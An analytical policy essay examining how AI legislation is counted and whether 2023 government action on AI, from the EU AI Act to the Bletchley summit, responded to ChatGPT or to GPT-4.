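Texas, North Dakota, Montana and Nevada hold no regular legislative session in even-numbered years, as Brennen and colleagues point out. Other states, including North Carolina and Oregon, hold shorter sessions then. Elections also fall in even years, and some researchers think legislatures are less active when their members are campaigning.

The legislative calendar may account for the whole increase in state AI laws from 2024 to 2025. The state totals in the two latest editions of the Index imply that Texas passed 12 AI laws in 2025, North Dakota 9, Montana 8 and Nevada 2, or 31 altogether. The other 46 states passed about 120. The four states had no regular session in 2024. If they passed no AI laws that year, the other 46 passed all 131 of that year's laws, slightly more than they passed in 2025.

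Comparing only odd years avoids this problem. State laws rose from 49 in 2023 to 150 in 2025. The jump in 2024 is even more striking because four states almost certainly passed none that year.

The number of states with a new AI law by 1 July fell from 39 in 2025 to 29 in 2026. Brennen suggests that federal efforts to stop state legislation may have had an effect. The legislative calendar in the same four states could also explain up to four of the drop of ten. Ten of the states without a new law were still in session, including California, which passed more AI laws than any other state in both 2024 and 2025.

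### Counts do not measure strictness or direction

Stanford HAI counts a law that mentions AI in passing the same as a law devoted to AI. When it sorted the 28 national laws of 2023 by relevance, it classed only two as fundamentally about AI. Another 18 had significant AI content but a broader subject, and the other eight barely dealt with AI. The count can also understate AI legislation, because one spending act may contain many separate AI provisions and still count once.

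State totals also shrink when one looks at what the laws do. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), an American research group, examined an earlier MultiState.ai count of 136 state AI laws for 2025 and found that 26 directly regulated AI companies. Of the more than 1,000 state bills introduced that year, most did such things as set up a committee to study AI or make people liable for distributing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. The newsletter, whose writer is wary of new rules on AI development, calls most of these bills harmless. A supporter of regulation might call them weak, but on either view most were not attempts to control AI developers. Hyperdimensional found many more substantive bills at the start of 2026, when the total number of new laws was running slightly behind the previous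 year's.

A count also doesn't show whether a measure tightens or loosens the rules. More of the national laws adopted in 2023 promoted AI than restrained it. Stanford HAI classified 13 as expansive, meaning that they aimed to build up a country's AI capabilities, and 8 as restrictive, meaning that they limited how people may use AI. A law could be both.

The problem is most serious for US federal regulations. The count barely changed, from 59 in 2024 to 58 in 2025, even though the policy changed direction. In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order and signed another, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which directed agencies to suspend or rescind actions under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy. In December he ordered the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Stanford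 HAI lists both Trump orders as examples of AI-related regulations. Presidential documents made up a large part of the 2025 total, with 28 of the 58 regulations coming from the Executive Office of the President.

A rule can count toward a year's total even if the government withdraws it that same year. In January 2025, shortly before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule extending export controls to some advanced AI models. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, but it still appears in the 2025 count of regulations.

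State laws also differ in whether they restrict AI or protect its use. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 limits the state government's power to restrict people's use of computers and AI tools. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, covering AI systems that affect decisions such as hiring and housing. Its legislators postponed the main compliance dates to mid-2026 and, in 2026, narrowed the law considerably. A yearly tally counts Colorado's original law as one law for 2024, the same as a law that took full effect immediately.

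## Did governments react to ChatGPT or to GPT-4?

Governments reacted to both, and for most of the decisions of 2023 nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Legislators in Brussels and Washington were already responding to ChatGPT before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, so GPT-4 did not start the surge. But most of the major decisions came after that date, and the people who pressed governments to act on catastrophic risks usually used GPT-4 as their reference point.

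The fifteen weeks between the two launches offer the cleanest evidence, because nothing officials did then could be a reaction to GPT-4's launch. But some people had already used GPT-4 without knowing it. In February 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to users on a waitlist, and on 14 March it disclosed that the chatbot had been running an early version of GPT-4. A week before that disclosure, Volpicelli's (2023) Politico article *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* attributed to ChatGPT a declaration of love to a New York Times journalist that Bing's chatbot had made. Some of the alarm in Brussels about ChatGPT was therefore about GPT-4.

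For each decision, it helps to know what was under way before November 2022, which system appears in the documents, and what reasons the officials involved gave. The table shows what was under way before November 2022.

| Decision or event | Date | Groundwork from before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| UK white paper on AI regulation | 29 March 2023 | AI strategy of 2021, policy paper of July 2022 |
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 | EU data protection law, in force since 2018 |
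| US Senate hearing with OpenAI's chief executive | 16 May 2023 | No major AI bill close to passing |
| European Parliament's position on the AI Act | 14 June 2023 | Commission proposal of April 2021 |
| China's interim rules on generative AI | July 2023 | Rules on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media, both 2022 |
| White House commitments by AI companies | July 2023 | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, October 2022 |
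| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | The same blueprint, and a federal risk framework in preparation since 2021 |
| Bletchley summit | 1–2 November 2023 | No public plan for a summit |

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the best documented case because its drafts are dated. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. National governments then amended it in the Council of the EU while the European Parliament prepared its own version, and the Council and Parliament had to agree on a final text. *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (Coulter and Mukherjee, 2023) reports that the Commission's 108-page proposal mentioned the word "chatbot" only once. The Commission had sorted AI systems by their use, so a program for screening job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter would not. A model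 that could do both jobs, and thousands of others, had no obvious place in this scheme.

The Council of the EU had started considering general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, traces the first move to November 2021, when Slovenia held the Council's rotating presidency and suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment. A French draft from May 2022 (Council of the EU, 2022) defined general-purpose AI systems. National officials discussed it on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

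The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) records that the member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the Council's final text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT came out, and sent it to ministers without changes. Ministers adopted it on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's release, so someone who looked only at the adoption date could mistake the text for a very fast reaction to the chatbot.

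Under the new Article 4b, some of the requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose AI, but only after the Commission had held a consultation, assessed the likely impact, and written an implementing act, a secondary rule over which the member states kept the final say. So by November 2022 governments had agreed that general-purpose AI needed rules, but had put off deciding what the rules would require. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) steering the bill, criticized this in Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* (2023). He said the Council had thought it too early to regulate models like ChatGPT, and that "the reality has changed since the fall". He was about to negotiate against the Council and had a reason to present its text as out of date, but the text did postpone the decision.

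Parliament's position changed in stages, and the early ones came before GPT-4. About two months after ChatGPT's launch, Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, said the chatbot showed why Europe needed a solid set of rules (Foo and Mukherjee, *Exclusive-ChatGPT in spotlight as EU's Breton bats for tougher AI rules*). In February Tudorache and his co-rapporteur, Brando Benifei, proposed adding programs that write complex text without human oversight to the high-risk list. Tudorache was still playing the subject down that month, telling Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. By 7 March Volpicelli was reporting that ChatGPT had forced the rulemakers to rethink their plans. The two MEPs presented their proposals on general-purpose AI on 14 March (Fortune, 2023), the day OpenAI released GPT-4, so they had almost certainly written them without GPT-4 in mind.

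The work became much faster after GPT-4. On 17 April the dozen MEPs working on the bill published an open letter promising rules "specifically tailored to foundation models", meaning large models on which other firms can build products. They also asked Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, to convene a global summit on AI (Members of the European Parliament, 2023). That day Tudorache and Benifei also proposed that companies disclose the copyrighted material they had used to train generative models. Coulter and Mukherjee, who interviewed four lawmakers and two other people close to the talks, report that the group reached a deal in 11 days. The deal left out stronger ideas, including a conservative MEP's proposal that companies ask rights holders for permission first and calls from inside and outside Parliament to ban ChatGPT or class it as high-risk.

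Two European Parliament committees approved the draft AI Act on 11 May by 84 votes to 7. According to Parliament's summary, *AI Act*, the committees' version would require developers of foundation models to assess and reduce risks, meet design and environmental requirements, and register in an EU database. Makers of generative models "like GPT" would also have to label AI-made content, design their models not to produce illegal material, and publish summaries of copyrighted training data. Unlike the Council, Parliament wrote these duties into the law itself and applied them to the model, before any firm had turned it into a product. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June with 499 votes in favour. Its announcement, reposted by the Bulgarian business association BIA as *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*, used ChatGPT as its example, while the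 committees' announcement had used GPT.

By November, the difference between a chatbot and the model behind it had become a legal question. France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on foundation models and wanted the models' developers to regulate themselves. Under their plan, the law would have covered the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4 (Fortune, 2023).

The Council's presidency, by then held by Spain, proposed a compromise on 28 November with extra duties for models that posed a "systemic risk". Under the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a model could qualify through training that used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps), a stand-in for capability, or through its reach, presumed for any model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A popular model could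 therefore have qualified by reach even if it was weaker than its rivals.

The negotiators reached a deal in early December. Fortune (2023) described an EU document that listed basic duties for nearly all general-purpose models, such as a copyright policy and a summary of training data, and further duties for those posing systemic risk. The computing threshold had fallen to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the November draft. Anderljung and Korinek (2024) note in *Frontier AI Regulation* that this was roughly the amount used to train the most powerful models of the day. The lower threshold therefore covered models of GPT-4's class, not just their successors.

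If OpenAI had released neither system, the AI Act would probably still have covered general-purpose AI, but in the Council's version, which left the requirements for later. ChatGPT made Parliament reopen the question. The detailed duties on models came after GPT-4, but MEPs had begun working toward them before its release, and I know of no draft that shows how far they would have gone without GPT-4.

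### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT sixteen days after GPT-4's release, for reasons that had little to do with GPT-4. On 30 March 2023 it told OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in the country. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. It also cited a fault on 20 March that had exposed some users' conversation titles and subscribers' payment details. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after adding a privacy notice, an age check and a form that let people object to the use of their data.

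These complaints depended on a company offering a chatbot to millions of people, many of whom typed in personal matters, and not on how capable the model was. The authority had already shown it was willing to act against this kind of product before GPT-4's release, when it took similar action in February against Replika, a much weaker companion chatbot. Italy is the clearest case of a government reacting to ChatGPT rather than to GPT-4. The authority could issue a binding order within four months of ChatGPT's launch because existing law already gave it the powers it needed.

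### Congress and the White House

Members of the US Congress began experimenting with ChatGPT almost at once. In January 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a resolution on AI that ChatGPT had written. Aleksander Madry testified at a House hearing on 8 March, six days before GPT-4's release.

The best-known hearing, held on 16 May by a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, drew on both ChatGPT and GPT-4. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a synthetic copy of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not make the same mistake with AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that a new agency should license the most capable models. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, had signed the open letter calling for a pause on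 systems stronger than GPT-4.

GPT-4 is easier to find than ChatGPT in the White House documents. In July seven companies made voluntary commitments on safety, including tests by outside experts before release. The commitments on particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The text listed GPT-4 first among its examples of current models, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2, and did not include ChatGPT.

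Biden's executive order of 30 October named neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4. It required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which, as Anderljung and Korinek point out, was more than anyone had yet used. Like the July commitments, this requirement applied to GPT-4's successors but not to GPT-4. Biden had tried ChatGPT. When his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, explained the president's interest to the Associated Press, he mentioned fake images of Biden and his dog, bad computer-written poetry, cloned voices, and a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI as the villain. Aides choose such anecdotes partly because they make good stories, but most of Reed's examples were things anyone could see or hear for themselves, and neither the images nor the voices came from GPT-4.

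Tudorache told Axios (2023) that he had been explaining the EU's approach on earlier trips to Washington, but that by September American lawmakers seemed motivated to act themselves. His comparison shows that the mood had changed since those trips, but not whether ChatGPT or GPT-4 caused the change.

### From the British white paper to Bletchley

The British government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, two weeks after GPT-4's release. Ministers proposed no new law and asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles, much as they had planned in July 2022. ChatGPT had been out for four months without changing the basic approach, and GPT-4 was released too late to change it.

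Ten weeks later Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. By then his government had promised £100 million, in April, for a task force on foundation models. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most eminent researchers in the field, had left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the government's statement afterwards mentioned "existential threats". Six days later hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak said publicly that the government was looking at the matter very carefully.

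This sequence suggests that the immediate influence on the summit came from scientists and company heads, many of whom had GPT-4 in mind. The summit's agenda also fits their concerns better than those of the average ChatGPT user, who was more likely to worry about cheating in schools. Twenty-eight governments, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But the MEPs had asked for a summit in April, before Sunak announced his, and a prime minister may also want a summit because it gives his country a leading role.

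### The case for GPT-4

The pause letter appeared on 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release. It was organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, and Elon Musk was among the signatories. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 1,000 technology figures had signed by the time the MEPs published their own letter agreeing with parts of the pause letter.

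Hinton gave the most direct testimony, telling MIT Technology Review in May 2023 that the new language models, especially GPT-4, had convinced him that machines were on track to become much more intelligent than he had expected. He also believed this on theoretical grounds, because many copies of a digital model can immediately share what each has learned, which human brains cannot do.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, has given a less clear account. He signed the pause letter and explained in April that he probably would not have done so a year earlier, because progress had since accelerated unexpectedly. In later interviews, however, he has traced his change of mind to the arrival of ChatGPT. People may simplify when they recall what changed their minds and when, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released only fifteen weeks apart.

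Within ten weeks of GPT-4's release, its capabilities had featured in an international campaign for a moratorium, a warning from one of the founders of the field and a Senate hearing, so it is wrong to call the reaction "muted". Three forecasters in Rosenberg and colleagues' study had also cited the release as a reason for more optimism. Maslej (2024), who manages Stanford's AI Index, recalls in *From Capability to Consequence* that people celebrated the model for handling images and for its exam results.

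The word fits better if it means that GPT-4 produced no separate wave of public excitement. Most people who tried the model did so inside ChatGPT or Bing, and the press often treated it as part of the same story. Eight days after GPT-4's release, the headline of AFP's *ChatGPT shakes up European Union's plans to regulate artificial intelligence* (2023) still mentioned only ChatGPT. The Jerusalem Post described GPT-4, the limit in the pause letter, as OpenAI's "latest iteration of ChatGPT". A newspaper reader in April 2023 might well have supported rules because of GPT-4 but told a pollster that the reason was ChatGPT.

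### The case for ChatGPT

Officials could try ChatGPT for themselves. Two German MEPs argued for controls on AI by delivering speeches it had drafted. Lieu and Blumenthal used it in much the same way, which no politician could have done with a bar exam score like GPT-4's.

In a Pew Research Center survey of 13–19 March 2023, 58 per cent of American adults had heard of ChatGPT, though only 14 per cent had used it. GPT-4 was released during the survey, so nearly all of this recognition must date from the fifteen weeks before. Politicians who spoke about ChatGPT could expect many voters to recognise the name.

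Local politicians in the US also became much more favourable to regulation, but the best survey of them cannot separate the effects of ChatGPT and GPT-4, because both were released between its two waves. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in the spring of 2022 and 504 in May and June of 2023. The share who thought that government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. It rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's long-run effects. In 2022, 37 per cent expected a good overall effect by 2100 and 35 per cent a bad one; in 2023, 22 per cent expected a good effect and 55 per cent a bad one.

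Hatz and colleagues describe the change as following ChatGPT's release, but their second survey wave also followed GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google. A wave in February 2023, before those three events, would have been far more informative. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out other influences, and list image generators and rival chatbots among the period's releases. The officials surveyed did not write the executive order or the AI Act, and 52 per cent of them felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

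Whether an official document names ChatGPT or GPT-4 is weaker evidence of what prompted it than it first appears. By mid-2023 GPT-4 was the strongest model on the market, so anyone drafting a rule for stronger models had to mention it or something like it, even if ChatGPT had prompted the rule. By then "ChatGPT" was also a common label for the whole technology, as well as the product through which subscribers used GPT-4. The order of events is better evidence, and it suggests that ChatGPT started the reaction in Brussels and in Congress, though it does not settle what sustained it.

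### Public attention and expert alarm

Both sets of evidence fit an account in which ChatGPT drew the public's attention to AI and GPT-4 alarmed the experts. On this view, politicians already had an audience for speeches about AI when scientists began to warn in March 2023 that the technology was moving faster than they had expected. The warnings received more coverage than they would have a year earlier, and politicians had specialists to advise them on what to do.

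The MEPs' letter of April 2023 is the best single piece of evidence that governments reacted to both releases. As quoted by The Next Web, the MEPs said that "widespread public access to powerful AI", together with rapid improvements in performance over the previous year, had prompted them to reflect on their work. ChatGPT provided the access, and GPT-4 was the latest and largest of the improvements. But the twelve MEPs were writing publicly and were about to ask for tougher rules, so they may have given the reasons they thought most persuasive rather than their actual reasons.

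The joint account also explains why the cases differ. Italy's order concerned a consumer product and was not a response to expert alarm about future systems. The Bletchley summit was about future systems, and Sunak announced it only after experts had warned about them. Parliament's version of the AI Act addresses both concerns by requiring labels that tell readers when text is AI-made and risk assessments from the developers of large models.

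This account divides the roles too neatly. Bengio dates his alarm to ChatGPT, and the Future of Life Institute was warning about general-purpose AI in 2021. The Council's work in 2022 shows that officials were not simply waiting for public opinion either. The account could also fit almost any evidence, because it attributes reactions with a public side to ChatGPT and those with a technical side to GPT-4. Records showing that officials planned the summit or the executive order's reporting rules before March 2023 would seriously weaken it.

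If the account is roughly right, it weakens the claim that capability mattered little in 2023. GPT-4's capability gain would have influenced governments through people who could judge it, even though most voters could not tell GPT-4 from ChatGPT.

### Bills and advocates that came first

Some of the people involved think that both launches get too much credit, because drafting laws takes people who have worked on the problem for years. Uuk writes that the Future of Life Institute and others pointed out the gap in the AI Act in a public consultation in August 2021. In his view, ChatGPT made a known problem "politically impossible to ignore". He is the institute's head of European policy and helped to shape these provisions, so he has an interest in stressing how early the warnings came, but the Council's drafts support his dates.

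China's regulators issued rules on "deep synthesis", their term for AI-generated media, on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. The rules required labels on certain kinds of machine-written text and on chatbots that imitate people. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China. When the regulators published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, they were probably responding to the chatbots that Chinese firms were racing to build in imitation of ChatGPT, but they were extending a programme they had already begun.

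Advocates were active throughout 2023. In April a group of specialists urged the EU to treat general-purpose AI as a serious risk. Hendrix (2023) reported this in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, four days before the MEPs' letter. Anderljung and Korinek recount that they and a coalition from universities, think tanks and companies introduced the term "frontier" AI in a white paper that July. They wanted risk assessments and outside scrutiny for the most capable models, and governments used the same term for the Bletchley summit in November. The White House's October 2022 blueprint dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and people's right to an explanation. It had no equivalent of the executive order's reporting threshold, which is closer to what the people worried about catastrophe were asking for.

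This is good evidence that advocates influenced the content of the rules, but it explains the timing less well. The Future of Life Institute had made its case in Brussels for more than a year before Tudorache told Reuters that generative AI was a discussion for another day, and he changed course within weeks. The advocates' arguments had not improved much in those weeks, but ChatGPT had become famous. Bills already in progress explain why Brussels could act in 2023, but they do little to explain why the US Senate, which had no such bill, held its hearing that May.

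### Evidence that would separate the causes

Dated internal records would be the best evidence on this question. If British officials were discussing a safety summit in January 2023, GPT-4 could not have prompted the idea. If they first mentioned it in May and referred to Hinton or the pause letter, the case that GPT-4 and the experts prompted it would be much stronger. Drafts of the executive order's reporting rules and the amendments MEPs exchanged between February and April would also help.

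Weekly counts of hearings and bills could show whether political attention was already rising before GPT-4 launched on 14 March 2023, and whether it rose faster afterwards. Yearly totals are too coarse to separate the two launches. Even weekly counts would need careful reading, since a hearing in April may result from an invitation sent in February. Bills that American state legislators filed in January and February 2023 are useful because their sponsors had seen ChatGPT but not GPT-4. If those bills dealt mostly with labels, deepfakes and schools, and later ones with dangerous capabilities, that would support the joint account.

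Comparisons between countries are harder to use, because politicians could read about what was happening elsewhere even when their own country lacked access. China had no official access to either system, and Italy lost ChatGPT for four weeks. Interviews with officials would fill some gaps, preferably checked against their calendars and emails, because most of them have by now heard that ChatGPT changed everything, and that may affect what they remember.

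## Why did a chatbot draw so much attention?

ChatGPT drew so much attention because millions of people could try it at once and it did something most of them had not expected from a computer. News organisations told the rest of the public about it, and specialists who had wanted rules on AI for years found officials more willing to listen. There is good evidence that attention rose, but it is harder to tell how much of the rise came from people using the chatbot and how much from companies and reporters talking about it.

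### From a web page to the political agenda

An issue is on the political agenda when officials give it serious attention. A new product has to get through several steps to reach the agenda, and most fail at one of them.

To draw wide attention, an AI product must be something people can try, and it must surprise them. OpenAI had sold programmers access to GPT-3 since 2020, but few other people saw it. Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. It got facts wrong, and Bareis (2026) describes it as a flop in *Ask Me Anything*, a study of the publicity around chatbots. Bareis points out that ChatGPT got facts wrong too, so accuracy does not explain why only ChatGPT succeeded. It probably succeeded because it was much more enjoyable to talk to.

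Reporters then spread the surprise to people who have not tried the product. News coverage has a stronger effect on which issues people think about than on what they conclude. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) reviews research from Sweden which found that issues came to seem more important to the public over time when traditional news media covered them more.

By this point officials were hearing about the issue from constituents, staff, reporters and experts. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both open letters of spring 2023, testified to the US Senate in July and December. In September Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament.

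Finally, someone needs a proposal that officials can adopt. A bill was already under negotiation in Brussels, while Congress, which had no major bill close to passing, held hearings.

Image generators had been through some of these steps earlier in 2022, with much less effect. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest three reasons why ChatGPT drew more discussion than DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. Many more jobs involve writing than making pictures. Readers also find it harder to tell machine-written text from human text than to spot an AI-made image. And Microsoft added ChatGPT's technology to products that people already used, which made it look respectable. Microsoft's adoption can't explain the attention in the first weeks, because ChatGPT reached a million users within five days and Microsoft did not open its Bing chatbot until February 2023.

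### Surprise depends on what people expected

One can write novelty as a difference:

novelty = observed performance − expected performance

Suppose we rate how well a program converses from 0 to 10, using invented numbers. A person who has only used a voice assistant expects a 2, then tries ChatGPT and finds a 6, which is 4 points higher than expected. A researcher who has spent the year with InstructGPT expects a 5.5, so the same 6 is half a point higher.

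Suppose a later model deserves a 9. The public already expects at least a 6, ChatGPT's rating, so the gap between the model and their expectations is at most 3. The gap will be smaller if people only ask the new model for letters and recipes, where it looks like a 6.5. If they also expect a better model every few months, they may not be surprised.

Some specialists said ChatGPT was a small step, as its technical history suggests. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that its techniques were not particularly innovative. He worked for a competitor whose own chatbot had just failed, but he was right about the techniques. GPT-4 surprised Geoffrey Hinton more than ChatGPT did. ChatGPT may therefore have been the largest surprise for the public, and GPT-4, released fifteen weeks later, the largest for specialists.

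This evidence comes from a few prominent people. A proper test would have surveyed both groups, before and after November 2022, about what they thought a chatbot could do. The Twitter data come closest to this in timing. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that people in jobs built on programming or mathematics joined the conversation earlier and were more positive, while people in writing jobs joined later and were more sceptical. But these reactions don't measure surprise. Programmers may have tweeted early because they follow technology news, and copywriters may have been sceptical because the chatbot threatened their income.

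### Six times as many articles

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, eight of them American, five British and five Indian. The articles ran from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it, about 6.4 times as many. The abstract gives a tenfold rise, which these averages do not support.

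The true increase may be somewhat smaller. Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, using the search terms "AI", "ChatGPT" and "Machine Learning". They kept only articles that mentioned AI, but the "ChatGPT" search would have found almost none from before the chatbot existed, which skewed the sample towards the later half of the period. They acknowledge that Google may also favour recent pages. Such bias alone is unlikely to explain a six-fold rise, especially since every Indian site in the sample increased its coverage about ten-fold.

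The study does not claim that ChatGPT caused the increase in coverage. In most of the outlets, between half and three quarters of the later articles mentioned the chatbot, which ties much of the coverage to it. But the later half of the period also included the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and the first weeks after Hinton left Google. Weekly counts from December 2022 to early March 2023, before those events, would be better evidence about ChatGPT than the six-month average.

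The articles also presented AI as a danger more often. Ryazanov and colleagues used software to label each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles containing at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Two people read 200 danger-related sentences from each half. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent.

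For a legislator who reads the news, the number of articles mattered more than this change in tone. By these percentages, about 50 articles a month had a danger-related label before the launch, and about 377 did afterwards. If the share had stayed at 37.7 per cent, there would still have been about 317. So about four fifths of the increase in these articles came from the growth in coverage, and the rest from the change in tone.

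### Who spoke about AI

In the news coverage sampled by Ryazanov and colleagues, sentences about AI referred more often to statements and to leaders, such as executives and lawmakers, after ChatGPT's launch. This is consistent with officials hearing about AI from experts and company heads, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that executives and politicians had more to say once the subject was popular.

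In Sweden, academics wrote more opinion articles on AI than politicians did. Bruinsma and colleagues searched Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 opinion pieces that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. Academics wrote 31, people in industry 15, politicians 14, and campaigning or other non-governmental groups 10. The other four had authors from both industry and universities. Such articles appeared much more frequently from January 2023.

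These counts cover more than two decades, so they don't show who led the debate in the months after ChatGPT. The sample is also small enough for one person to affect the results. One mathematician wrote four of the eleven articles about long-term risk, and no other mathematician wrote any. The figures for politicians are inconsistent, because the study's breakdown by type of risk accounts for 12 of their articles, not 14. Bruinsma and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

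Still, the pattern is unusual for Sweden, where voters followed party politicians' opinions on computers and robots in the 1980s and 1990s, according to earlier work cited by Bruinsma and colleagues. On AI, politicians wrote nothing about long-term risk and mostly did not discuss risk at all. They may have had little reason to write, because the important decisions on AI rules were being made in Brussels. Opinion pages also favour people with recognised expertise, and politicians have other ways to change laws.

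### Local officials wanted rules but not particular ones

Among American local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023, support for regulating AI in general rose by 18 points as AI drew this attention. But Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in support for any specific policy, such as stronger antitrust law, a tax on robots or checks for bias in hiring software. Officials' expectations of how AI would affect jobs, surveillance, misinformation and the other things the survey asked about between 2025 and 2050 also didn't change significantly. Only their overall view of AI's effects up to 2100 became clearly more negative.

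Officials had apparently come to want something done about AI without changing their minds about what to do or what harm AI would cause over the next few decades. That is roughly the pattern to expect if their attention had risen faster than their knowledge. Across both years, 57 per cent thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any decisions about AI in the next few years.

The survey was better at detecting the change in general support than changes in support for particular policies. Every official answered the general question, but each saw only five of the fifteen policy questions, so only about 170 of the roughly 500 people surveyed each year answered each one. The survey could easily have missed a shift of several points in support for a policy. It also used a separate sample each year, so Hatz and colleagues could not track how any official's views changed.

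### Four theories, and what each implies for a stronger model

Political scientists had explanations for surges of attention like this one long before ChatGPT. Four of them are useful here because they lead to different expectations about a second, more capable system.

*Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" in American public opinion, in which a problem suddenly becomes prominent, stays so briefly, and fades while still largely unsolved. At first, specialists are worried but the public is not. Then a dramatic event causes alarm, along with confidence that society can fix the problem. People gradually learn that fixing it would cost money or mean giving up something they like. They become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes their attention. The problem then gets less attention than at its peak but usually more than it had at the start, and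 the offices and programmes that governments set up during the excitement often survive.

On Downs's account, a stronger model released while interest is falling would get a weaker reaction than ChatGPT did. The number of witnesses before Congress fits his account, since it peaked in 2023 and then fell, but stayed well above its 2022 level. Laws and regulations kept increasing after the hearings peaked, which is also compatible with it. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood tested the idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) and found that organisational activity in government was highest during or immediately after the peak of public concern. However, Downs was thinking of problems that stay much the same while people lose interest, whereas AI companies keep releasing new systems, any of which could start a new cycle.

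Thomas Birkland's work on focusing events began with disasters such as hurricanes and oil spills. He defined focusing events as sudden, rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland argued that what follows depends on the kind of event and on how interested groups are organised, as some try to expand the issue and others try to contain it.

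ChatGPT fits this definition badly in one respect, because its launch harmed nobody. Rauchfleisch and colleagues can call it a focusing event only because they also count impressive feats and staged product launches. In a later conference draft, Birkland (2019) says that his studies had narrowed the definition to events in a particular place at a particular time, but ChatGPT was a website and not tied to a particular place. It did reach the public and policymakers together, since both could discover it on the same day.

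On Birkland's account, a model's capability matters politically only if it leads to a visible event. A much stronger model that excels at mathematics would draw little political reaction, while a weaker one that caused a public accident could draw a strong one. That reaction would meet more organised resistance than in 2023, because companies and other groups had far more lobbyists working on AI by 2025.

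John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on 247 interviews with people working on American health and transport policy. Kingdon saw three mostly independent processes: people notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and politics changes through elections, shifts in public mood and new officeholders. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens for a short time, and someone with a favourite proposal can attach it to the current problem. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a review of research on focusing events, explains that these events are one way a window can open, but cautions that they work differently at different times and across policy areas.

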